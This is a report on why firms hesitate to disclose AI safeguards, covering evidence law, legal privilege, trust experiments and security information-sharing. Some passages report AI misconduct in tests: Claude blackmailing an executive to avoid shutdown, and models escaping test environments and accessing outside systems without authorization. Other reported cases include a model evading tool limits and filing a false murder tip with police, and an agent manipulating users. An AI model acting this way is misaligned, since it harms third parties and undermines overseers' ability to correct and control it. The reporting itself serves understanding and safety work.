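US law partly protects firms that improve a safeguard after an accident. Under *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a firm takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, nobody may use that measure in court to prove that the firm was negligent or its product defective. The main reason for the rule, according to the committee that drafted it, is that firms should not have to fear making things safer. The committee also argued that an improvement isn't an admission of fault, since a firm may learn from a pure accident, and cited a nineteenth-century English judge who denied that a world that "gets wiser as it gets older" must have been foolish before.

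If Larkfield adopted its approval rule after a theft, the supplier harmed by the theft couldn't use the rule in federal court to prove that Larkfield had been careless. This would hold even if Larkfield had described the rule in a newspaper. But the protection has several limits that matter for AI safeguards.

The evidence rule covers only measures that the firm takes after the harm. Once Larkfield's approval rule is in place at 12 branches, a supplier who loses money in a later theft at another branch can use it as evidence. A safeguard that works is usually already running when somebody gets hurt, so the evidence rule rarely applies to it. Most federal courts also let a plaintiff use as evidence safeguards adopted by firms that are not being sued, so Larkfield's approval rule could count against another wholesaler.

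A court may also admit a later measure for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the firm disputes the point, showing that a precaution was feasible. In the drafting committee's example, a plaintiff blamed a plane crash on a badly designed alternator shaft. The court let the jury hear that the manufacturer had since changed the design, because it showed that a safer one was possible. If Larkfield told a judge that no wholesaler could realistically check new accounts, the supplier could bring up the approval rule. Larkfield could prevent this by conceding that such checks are feasible.

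Courts disagree about which safety measures taken after an injury should be kept out of evidence. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) compares two cases over medical products. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance Co.*, a woman lost most of a toe after using a cooling device continuously while recovering from surgery. The manufacturer later changed the label to warn against using it for more than 12 hours a day. A federal appeals court excluded the label change and considered the manufacturer's reasons for it irrelevant. In a 2021 case over hernia mesh, a federal judge required some causal connection between the injury and the later measure, since otherwise even a change made ten years afterwards could be excluded. McQuillan favours this narrower reading.

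The disagreement matters for AI developers because they change their models and safeguards constantly, often for reasons unrelated to any particular injury. If a developer improved a classifier in June to stop one kind of attack, and the change also blocked a different kind that had hurt somebody in May, a court following *Chlopek* would probably exclude evidence of the change. A court that required a connection between the change and the injury might admit it.

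The rule also protects safety measures more clearly than explanations of them. OpenAI's later improvements to its safeguards might fall under it, but a statement that the old safeguards weakened in long conversations isn't an improvement. Some state courts admit more evidence. California's supreme court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims, in which a plaintiff needs to prove only that a product was defective. The Raine family's suit includes such a claim. In Texas, under Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence, a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer about a defect can be used against the manufacturer to prove the defect. If courts treat an AI model as a product, a developer's written warning to Texas customers about a weak safeguard could be used as evidence against the developer.

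A firm that quietly improves a safeguard after an accident has fairly good legal protection, at least in federal court, but much less if it explains to others what was wrong with the old one.

### How legal advice keeps findings off paper

The best evidence of how lawyers respond to these risks comes from computer security. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines what happens to knowledge when lawyers direct the investigation of a security breach. It draws on 69 interviews, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. The interviewees included lawyers from 70 percent of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, but did not include companies' own general counsel.

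Lawyers direct these investigations largely because of legal privilege, a right to keep certain documents or communications out of court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, including advice for which the lawyer needs a technical expert. A related protection, work-product immunity, covers material prepared because a lawsuit is expected. After a breach, a company therefore often has its law firm hire the investigators, hoping that their findings will count as part of the legal work.

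This failed in a case against the bank Capital One. In 2019 hackers stole personal data belonging to about 100 million of its customers. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the day after it discovered the theft, and together they hired Mandiant, a security company. After months of work, Mandiant wrote a report on how the attack happened, which safeguards failed and what the bank should do next. Debevoise received the report first, then passed it to the bank's lawyers, its board and some of its technical staff.

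Customers sued Capital One after its data breach, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's report on the breach. The judge concluded that the bank would have needed essentially the same report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. Mandiant had already been working for the bank before the breach, and the bank had given copies of the report to technical and management staff. The features that made the report useful for improving security therefore weakened the claim that it was a legal document.

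Several lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they had changed their advice after this ruling. One had arranged a written report in about three quarters of cases before the ruling, and estimated that at least three quarters of cases now had none. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

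The lawyers worried especially about recommendations. One gave the hypothetical example of a client that made only three of the nine improvements investigators listed. If one of the other six would have prevented a later breach, the list would help to prove negligence. Lawyers therefore asked investigators to leave recommendations out, give them orally, or let the law firm summarize them. Investigators complained that lawyers made mistakes when passing on technical advice. They also said that IT managers found it harder to get money for a new safeguard without an outside expert's written recommendation.

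At Larkfield, an investigator might discover that clerks who called the number in last year's contract had stopped every false invoice, while those who called the number printed on the invoice had stopped none. If the lawyer tells him to explain this to the finance director by telephone and write nothing down, she may remember only that clerks should call suppliers. When she leaves the company a year later, Larkfield has nothing to share, even if a new law removes all its liability.

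Outsiders learn even less, because lawyers fear that a company will lose its legal privilege if it shows a protected document to anyone else. Insurers therefore almost never receive written findings. One broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them take photographs. With written findings, insurers could compare thousands of breaches and work out which safeguards prevent losses. One underwriter had overhauled their company's approach to ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, from personal understanding and "not from real data".

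The few reports that lawyers allow are not typical. Several lawyers would commission a written report when a client had good security and attackers got in anyway, but not when its security had been very poor. A researcher who collected only written reports would therefore underestimate how often firms lacked basic safeguards.

### How much of this anyone has measured

The court order against Capital One is a fact, and lawyers and investigators agree that written reports have become rarer. But the percentages are individual interviewees' recollections, and Schwarcz and colleagues accept that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Nobody has compared similar breaches with and without a written report to see whether the report raised the damages, or whether firms without one had more breaches later.

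Lawyers may overestimate the legal risk. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that most breaches lead to no lawsuit or regulatory action, and that the lawsuits seldom succeed. A lawyer may well be blamed for a report that helps the other side, but not for a safeguard that never spreads because the lawyer advised silence. Some interviewees also suspected that law firms specializing in breaches exaggerated the importance of privilege because it kept the firms in charge of the work.

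The evidence on work done before a breach is more encouraging. Privilege rarely covers routine security tests. When the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014, a court ruled that they were ordinary business, not legal advice. Yet most interviewees thought that firms kept testing because the benefit of preventing a breach far outweighed the risk that a test result would appear in court. But lawyers tried to soften the language of some assessments, and one told a security firm to leave a damning report in draft.

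If AI safeguards follow the same pattern, fear of lawsuits will not stop many firms from testing them. It will do more damage after an incident, when a firm can best learn why one safeguard failed and another worked. The comparison has limits, because a large data breach exposes a company to claims from millions of customers, while a failed AI safeguard may harm one person or nobody.

### When records lower liability

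Many lawyers and researchers argue that a firm with good safeguards is safer with records than without them. Kierans and colleagues claim that documentation reduces liability for responsible AI developers, and their best evidence comes from nuclear power. They cite a study by Decker and Rauhut in which judges, attorneys and insurers said that thorough records of how a nuclear operator managed its risks could substantially reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to obtain. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on Japanese nuclear companies before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which habitually overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" and so let serious problems persist despite formal compliance.

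The nuclear findings, like the fears of breach lawyers, are mostly expectations. They record what judges and insurers say they would reward, but don't compare what similar operators with and without good records paid. US law also caps nuclear operators' liability, while AI developers have no such cap.

Still, the argument is convincing for some firms. A firm accused of carelessness needs to show what it did, which is hard without written records, even if its safeguards were very good. Records should help a firm if its safeguards are at least as good as its competitors', its staff follow them, and it fixes the weaknesses it finds or writes down a good reason for leaving them. They help most where an insurer or regulator will ask for them anyway. Several breach lawyers made exceptions for this reason, and asked for written reports when a closely regulated client needed to show that it had responded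 properly.

Records are much more dangerous for a firm that tests its safeguards, learns that they fail and does nothing. This may be good for society, since negligence law is supposed to put pressure on such firms. But firms can relieve that pressure more cheaply by not testing, or not recording the results, than by fixing the safeguard. A statutory safe harbor that rewarded testing and repair could make avoiding tests or records less attractive.

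A firm can benefit from good records without publishing them. Larkfield could keep its test results and branch comparison private and produce them only if somebody sued. It would still get most of the legal benefit, but other wholesalers would learn about the approval rule only if the case went to trial.

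## How the public, investors and the press react to disclosure

A firm that faces little legal risk may still expect bad press. Reputational asymmetry means that disclosing problems hurts a firm's reputation more than disclosing good practices helps it. The evidence supports only part of this idea. Disclosed failures attract criticism, and later fixes seem to attract less attention. But there is little evidence that people think less of a firm simply because it describes a safeguard, and listed companies that voluntarily discuss their computer security tend to be worth more than those that don't.

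### The penalty for admitting to AI use

The best-known experiments test a related disclosure, that someone used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Disclosing AI use reduced trust in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less if he used it for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when their advertisements disclosed it, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less.

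In a follow-up experiment reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse company and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some participants, chosen at random, saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Participants who saw the disclosure found the director's way of working less typical, and therefore thought him less committed to his job and less authentic.

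A safeguard such as telephoning a supplier before paying looks like extra effort, whereas letting ChatGPT write a dismissal letter looks like a shortcut. If trust depends on how committed an organization seems, disclosing the approval rule should make people trust Larkfield more.

Less encouragingly, Ober reports that trust still fell when the researchers tried softer disclosures, including one saying that a person had reviewed the AI's output. Mentioning this safeguard didn't make up for admitting that AI was used. If Larkfield tells its suppliers that a clerk checks the AI agent's payments, some will learn for the first time that it has an AI agent. These experiments don't show how suppliers who already knew about the agent would react to learning about the clerk.

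The penalty may also depend on how normal AI use has become. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) found that a programmer's seniority biased colleagues' reviews of the code, but disclosure of AI use did not. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the studies showing a penalty used American, Dutch and British samples, and that disclosure in advertising had both positive and negative effects. As AI becomes more familiar, firms may lose less by explaining how they control it.

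### Experiments closer to safeguards

Experiments on disclosing safeguards themselves are rare. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) included one on an unusual kind of safeguard. It asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest AI model had feelings. Some participants learned that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, and others that it had none. When the company had safeguards, 48 percent of the public gave a supportive answer, compared with 21 percent when it had none. Among AI researchers, the figures were 56 and 22 percent.

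People therefore respond to safeguards when someone tells them plainly that the safeguards exist. But these safeguards protected an imaginary AI rather than the public. A real firm can also say nothing, and its customers may then assume it has safeguards anyway.

A safeguard can lower trust in an AI system by working as intended. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants dealt with an AI agent that tried to manipulate them, and some of them used an interface that exposed its tactics. The agent changed these participants' beliefs less, and they rated its intentions much lower, at 3.51 on average compared with 5.02 in the other group. This was a sensible reaction to a manipulative agent, but it means that a company's product with such a warning system could look worse than an equally manipulative product without one.

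By the end of the same experiment, after the researchers had told everyone about the manipulation, trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups, which suggests that one firm's failure may harm others. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, such industry-wide damage gives firms a reason to help one another with security. A short experiment can't show whether the damage lasts or whether customers would instead move to a competitor.

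The amount of detail in a disclosure may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested notices about AI use on 40 news readers. A one-line notice did not reduce trust. A detailed notice lowered the average score for lifestyle articles from 9.94 to 9.18, but had no such effect for political articles. The sample is too small to settle much, though a cautious communications department could take the result as another reason to keep disclosures brief.

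People may object to the mere existence of some safeguards. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use its model Claude while protecting their privacy. The paper acknowledges that users might find the tool invasive and lose trust in AI assistants, and that the usage figures it contains could help competitors. Anthropic published it anyway, partly because it thought being open about the tool's purpose and limits was better than building it in secret. Any developer that monitors its customers for misuse has a similar problem, because it hopes to reassure the same people it monitors.

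### What share prices show

The strongest evidence against reputational asymmetry comes from the stock market. In *Market Value of Voluntary Disclosures Concerning Information Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Sohail (2010) examined what listed American companies chose to write about computer security in their filings. They compared 1,641 firm-years (one company in one year) that had such disclosures with 19,266 that did not. Disclosure was associated with a higher market value. One category of disclosure, "proactive security activities", described steps a company was taking to improve its security, which is close to practice sharing.

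*To Tell or Not to Tell* (Sohail, 2006), an earlier dissertation on the same question, found the largest effects among firms that depend heavily on technology and data. The results held when Sohail compared matched pairs of firms and when he corrected for firms choosing whether to disclose. He took them as support for signaling, the idea that firms with good news choose to disclose it.

But a higher value doesn't prove that disclosure caused it. Only about 8 percent of the firm-years included a disclosure, so the companies that disclosed were unusual. A well-run company may both write more about security and earn more for other reasons, and statistical corrections can't remove every such difference. A general description in an annual report also exposes a firm much less than publishing a failure rate would.

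Researchers usually measure the cost of bad news with an event study, which compares a company's share price after an announcement with what the price would probably have been otherwise. They first use earlier months to estimate how the shares normally move with the market. They then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return),

where *a* is the share's usual drift and *b* is how strongly it follows the market. Suppose a listed wholesaler worth $500 million has an *a* of zero and a *b* of 1.2. On the day it announces a data theft, the market rises 1 percent, so its shares should rise 1.2 percent. They fall 0.8 percent instead. The abnormal return is −2 percent, or $10 million. Researchers repeat this for many companies and take the average, so that unrelated news about each company tends to cancel out.

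If investors expect the theft to cost $9 million in repairs, lawyers and compensation, only $1 million of the $10 million reflects customers' lost trust. Listed companies that lose personal data suffer a significant fall in market value, but the average fall is about the size of the direct costs. For thefts of customer data in particular, investors on average seem to lower the company's value by those costs and not for any further damage to its reputation.

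Event studies can't separate the cost of a breach from the cost of admitting it, because a breach that stays secret doesn't affect the share price. They also miss the effect of news that investors had already heard, harm that appears months later, and every company without listed shares, including Larkfield. A steady share price doesn't show that employees, regulators or suppliers took the news calmly.

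Investors don't welcome every voluntary statement about security, either. *SEC Cybersecurity Guidelines*, a study of the risk warnings in company filings, found that share prices generally fell when companies added new warnings about computer security. Investors apparently took the warnings as a sign of trouble rather than of attentive management. This appears to contradict Gordon, Loeb and Sohail, but the two studies cover different disclosures. Investors learn of a danger from a new warning, whereas they can see from a description of security work that someone is dealing with one. If investors make that distinction, fear of their reaction is a weak reason to keep a working safeguard secret.

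### The blackmail test

Journalists have less room than investors for this kind of distinction. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a *System Card* (2025), a long document about the model's tests. The *System Card* included, for the first time, a detailed assessment of whether the model pursued aims its developers had not intended. Anthropic also introduced stronger safeguards with the release, against theft of the model's weights and against its misuse to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

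Journalists kept retelling the part of this work that involved blackmail. In a fictional company, Claude read emails suggesting that it would be shut down and threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post later described blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96 percent of the scenarios in the 2025 tests, and explained that the company was simulated and that other developers' models behaved similarly. Anthropic became associated with a problem that its competitors shared, partly because it had looked for the problem and published what it found.

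Anthropic then worked on the problem, and new training methods cut the blackmail rate in the tests from 96 percent to zero, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Trained Claude to Resist Blackmail*. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe the outcome more cautiously, as "substantial progress". This safeguard, which had a measured result, did get some coverage. AI Productivity put the fix in its headline and explained why the method mattered. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* also reported that newer models no longer showed the behaviour, but its headline was about the threats.

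Even the favourable story depended on the earlier bad one. Few readers would care that a model no longer blackmails people unless they had heard that it once did. If a developer had found and fixed the same problem before telling anyone, its announcement would have been much less interesting to readers.

Publishing a test can also make people suspicious of the publisher. In July 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a constructed scenario in which Claude defied a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive to raise a safety concern. It noted that such scenarios raise questions about company incentives and what the findings can prove. These are fair questions, but they mean a developer can face criticism both for the behaviour it found and for its reasons for testing.

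These stories illustrate the asymmetry but don't measure it. A proper test would take a large sample of published safety papers, separate findings about failures from findings about fixes, and count how often the press covered each.

### The incidents disclosed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet.

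Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR and discovered the incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several less serious problems. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. It had briefed the White House and told each government agency involved.

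In a test on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quoted their reminder that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Their complaint about the delay was reasonable, but a developer could respond to it either by disclosing sooner or by not disclosing at all.

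The murder tip made the headlines, but the report also contained a detail that other developers could use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Claude's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data or buying anything, but not from submitting forms. Any company that lets an agent browse the web could check its own instructions for the same gap.

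The disclosures also drew scrutiny from regulators. Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report from December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, since it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

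All of these disclosures were about failures, not working safeguards, so they can't show directly how the public treats a company that reports good practice. They also don't show that disclosing the failures made things worse. The Commission is interested in models that hacked outside organizations, and it might have reacted more harshly if one of those organizations had revealed the attack first.

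These reactions matter for safeguards because a safeguard is hard to explain without saying what it is for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Other developers might well want to copy it, but Anthropic could hardly have described it without readers asking whether its models had tried to escape.

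### When confession pays

A company that admits a fault usually does better than one whose fault somebody else exposes, an effect psychologists call "stealing thunder". *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) summarizes research in which people who confessed first seemed more credible and trustworthy than people whom a third party exposed. Schilke and Reimann found the same for AI use. In their own account of the research, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), they write that trust fell most steeply when others uncovered the use later.

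Suppose Larkfield would lose 10 points in a survey of suppliers' trust if it announced the $48,000 theft itself, and 25 points if a newspaper revealed it. Larkfield should then announce the theft if the chance of exposure is above 40 percent, because the expected loss from staying silent would be more than 10 points.

This reasoning gives Larkfield no incentive to publish the approval rule. A journalist may expose a firm for hiding a theft, but is unlikely to expose one for hiding a precaution that works. The threat of exposure therefore encourages firms to report incidents much more than to share practices, even if the public would react well to both.

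### Why prevented harm earns little credit

In Larkfield's comparison between branches, the approval rule seemed to prevent about 15 thefts in six months. No supplier can thank Larkfield for this, because nobody knows which suppliers would have lost money. Suppliers who received the right payment noticed nothing unusual, and because they expected the money, they see a correct payment as ordinary service and a theft as a breach of trust.

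Larkfield could seek credit by publishing the comparison, but to show that the rule prevented 15 thefts, it would have to disclose 27 that succeeded, 21 of them at branches without the rule. A local newspaper could truthfully report that a kitchen wholesaler's AI had paid thieves 27 times, and 21 suppliers could ask why their branch had no rule. A vaguer announcement would avoid the embarrassment but omit the evidence that the rule worked.

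Organizations earn credit for an improvement more easily when the audience already knows about the danger, as with the blackmail tests, or when a customer comparing two sellers asks both for results. In either case, someone has a failure rate in mind to judge the improvement against.

Companies also keep quiet about good environmental practice, a habit known as greenhushing. *Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2017) compared sustainability audits of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with the businesses' websites. The websites mentioned only 30 percent of the measures the businesses took, and the businesses played the subject down so that customers wouldn't feel guilty. The sample is small and a guest house has little in common with an AI developer, but these owners kept quiet even though they had done nothing wrong and had no valuable secret to protect. They seem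 to have thought their guests would rather not think about the subject, and Larkfield's finance director may think the same about suppliers and thieves.

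## What measurements of security information-sharing show

Many companies share information about computer attacks with their competitors, and since 2015 a US law has protected those that do. Researchers and government inspectors have measured part of this sharing, and found millions of traces of attacks in public channels but very few descriptions of remedies, although the law protects both. But most of the specialists Chi surveyed shared their findings in small trusted groups, and nobody has measured what members of such groups share with each other.

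### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies voluntarily exchange information about cyber threats with the US government and with one another. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025), the Act protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing and from antitrust claims that competitors might otherwise face for exchanging information. It also exempts the shared information from federal and state disclosure requirements. In return, companies must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

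The Act covers defensive measures as well as threat indicators. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, summarizes the legal definition of a defensive measure as an "action, device, procedure, technique, or other measure" that detects, prevents or mitigates a cyber threat or vulnerability. Since a procedure can qualify, Congress protected the sharing of at least some security practices, along with warnings about attackers.

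The Act would probably cover a description of how Larkfield screens invoices for hidden instructions to its agent, because those instructions are an attack on a computer system. It less clearly covers the rule about phoning suppliers, because an ordinary false invoice deceives its reader without tampering with any system, and a court might not count that as a cyber threat.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the Act's current definitions cover much of what AI needs. He still wanted Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on answers from another company's model. Safeguards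 against a model's own mistakes, such as dangerous medical advice, fit the definitions least well because those mistakes may not involve an attacker.

The Act also protects a firm from liability only for sharing information about a safeguard, and not for the safeguard's failure. If Larkfield explains its rule to other wholesalers and then pays a thief anyway, the supplier can presumably still sue it for carelessness. So even if the Act covered every AI safeguard, much of the legal risk that makes firms cautious about describing theirs would remain.

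### What the public feeds contain

Security companies and volunteers publish threat data in feeds that other firms' software can read. Many feeds use a format called STIX, which has a separate type of entry for each kind of information. An "indicator" might hold a malicious web address, while a "course of action" holds a remedy. For *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues gathered the entries that ten public sources had shared between October 2014 and April 2023, about 6.4 million after removing duplicates. The table shows the number of entries of three types in the older and newer versions of STIX, and each type's share of all entries in that version.

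| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 3,846,499 (98.77%) | 2,342,261 (94.93%) |
| Attack methods | 3,734 (0.10%) | 1,662 (0.07%) |
| Courses of action | 3,768 (0.10%) | 1,181 (0.05%) |

Only about one entry in 1,300 described a remedy. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90 percent of the data. Only 0.09 percent of the indicators in the older version came with a detection rule, which lets the recipient's software recognize the attack automatically.

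These percentages exaggerate the neglect of remedies. Attackers constantly change their files and addresses, and one ransomware program produced a new variant every 15 seconds. Each variant needs its own indicator, whereas a single remedy may work against all of them. General descriptions of attack methods are a fairer comparison because they don't multiply in this way. The feeds held few of either, but remedies were nearly as common, with 4,949 courses of action and 5,396 descriptions of attack methods.

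Indicators are plentiful partly because software can collect and send them. Larkfield's mail filter could automatically forward the address that sent a false invoice, but a clerk would have to explain the habit of calling the number in last year's contract. People inside AI companies and security teams often complain that they have no time to write up their work, and the feeds are consistent with that. Lack of demand is a less likely reason, since Jin and colleagues cite a survey in which many organizations valued attack methods and security rules more than simple indicators.

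Even the plentiful data had gaps. The sources together published about 2,063 different entries a day, while one testing institute recorded more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily. Of the web addresses, 72 percent appeared in the feeds no later than the day they reached VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses with many antivirus programs. Malware signatures took much longer to appear. Only two of the sources listed the first known sample of WannaCry, a ransomware program, 96 and 109 days after its first detection.

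Accuracy varied too. In 19 percent of the entries meant to name an attacker, the producer named a malicious program or an attack method instead. Among web addresses from a recent two-year period, VirusTotal flagged 99.8 percent of those with a named producer and 78 percent of those without one. Nearly all the named entries came from a single source, PhishTank, so the difference may reflect that source's accuracy rather than people taking more care when their name is on the data.

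Jin and colleagues didn't check whether the courses of action worked or whether anyone used them. They began with 84 services connected with the format but excluded 19 because they required payment or belonged to closed communities. A firm that wanted to describe a valuable remedy might well prefer to share it through one of those 19.

### What 4,000 volunteers added

*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a larger group produces better information by studying the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which had more than 4,000 members and was the largest volunteer security-sharing community known at the time. The coalition published a free blocklist of web domains that a firm's software could refuse to open.

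Most of the coalition's list came from threat data that the security industry already had. Members also submitted domains, but the coalition checked these automatically with VirusTotal and set a high threshold, so many never reached the list. The check kept false alarms low, but it also let the list shift towards general abuse such as phishing, which firms already had defenses against. Eventually, only 1.4 to 3.6 percent of the domains were related to COVID-19.

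The few domains related to COVID-19 were the most useful part of the list. Existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4 percent of all the listed domains when the coalition added them, but only 25.1 percent of the COVID-19 ones. The coalition contributed the most new information where its members knew something the usual channels had missed, but its quality check tended to remove that kind of information.

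An exchange of AI safeguards could easily make the same mistake. If a trade association accepted a safeguard only after two other firms had confirmed that it worked, it would publish plenty of common advice, such as using strong passwords, but would exclude Larkfield's contract habit because no other firm had heard of it. It might be better to accept unconfirmed practices and label them as unconfirmed, so that each firm could decide how much checking to do.

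### Who passes information on

A feed shows what firms shared but not what they kept. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, observed some of both. They wrote harmless programs that behaved suspiciously and submitted them to 30 security vendors, including antivirus companies and services that run suspicious files in isolation. When run, each program contacted a unique web address that recorded where it was running, and left behind a marked copy of itself.

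Suppose the researchers submit a program to vendor A, and an hour later vendor B visits the program's address. Since nobody else had the program, A must have passed on either the program or the address. The researchers could follow several such steps because each copy carried a record of the earlier ones.

Two thirds of the vendors analyzed what they received, and the first analysis almost always came within half an hour. Only 17 percent shared what they had extracted. Antivirus companies rarely passed anything on. Much of the exchange depended on four vendors that both collected and redistributed information. Most of the others received information or produced their own without sharing it further. Some vendors also waited hours or days to share, which made others take up to 20 percent longer to block or suspend an address.

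When information did spread, it was useful, nearly always leading somebody to disrupt the supposed threat. The low figure for sharing is therefore hard to explain by a lack of demand. It resembles the free riding that Gordon and colleagues predicted. Many of these vendors also sell threat intelligence, so sharing their findings might mean giving away what they sell.

Galloway and colleagues measured what vendors did, not why. Their method also doesn't detect sharing that never leads a recipient to run the program or look up its address, such as a written report to a customer. Some vendors may have recognized the programs as harmless and seen no reason to warn anyone. Still, the vendors had finished the analysis and could send the results automatically, so the effort of writing and unawareness of what they knew can't explain much of their silence. Commercial motives and habit are more likely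 causes.

### The government's free exchange

In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) to put the 2015 Act into practice. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs it. A company signs an agreement and sets up a server that connects to its security equipment, so the equipment can send and receive threat data in real time. The agency removes the contributor's identity before sharing the data. Membership is free, and the system costs the government about $1 million a month.

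AIS combined legal protection, anonymity and a central body to run the exchange, which are similar to the remedies people now propose for AI. In DHS OIG's figures on the results, the last column counts indicators and defensive measures together.

| Year | Participants | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
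| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The number of participants fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024. The Act gave firms legal protection throughout that period, so a change in protection can't explain the fall. The Record reported that the inspector general blamed the agency for having no strategy to recruit and keep members who supplied data, and the agency was still developing one four years after the peak.

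Changes in volume mostly reflect the decisions of two large contributors. A federal partner that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part, and the 2022 total fell sharply. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* notes that CISA partly attributed the drop to this loss. In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined and added more than 4 million items to each of two collections, one for federal agencies and one open to all members. Its items made up 83 percent of the federal collection and 89 percent of the open one.

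Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, modestly above the year before. The total also adds the two collections together, and the platform's items seem to appear in both, so the number of different items was probably not much more than half the published figure. A reader who saw only that sharing had grown tenfold in a year would greatly overestimate how willing the typical firm had become to share.

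Participants had reasons to lose interest. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* describes an earlier inspection of 2019 and 2020, which found that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". More recently, officials told DHS OIG that members could handle the volume but struggled to identify what was relevant to their own sector. The Department of Energy's inspector general (DOE OIG) recorded "information-sharing fatigue" from the large number of indicators, but found no effect on how much anyone shared.

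DHS OIG also asked what kept federal agencies from contributing. Some preferred to share only with other agencies, some didn't want to use staff time preparing their information for outsiders, and others thought they had nothing new to offer. None of these reasons involved lawsuits, which federal agencies have less reason to fear than companies do. The inspector general also asked 135 participants for their views on AIS, but only ten replied, all of them private. Those ten found the program useful, but participants who stayed in it and chose to reply were likely to think so.

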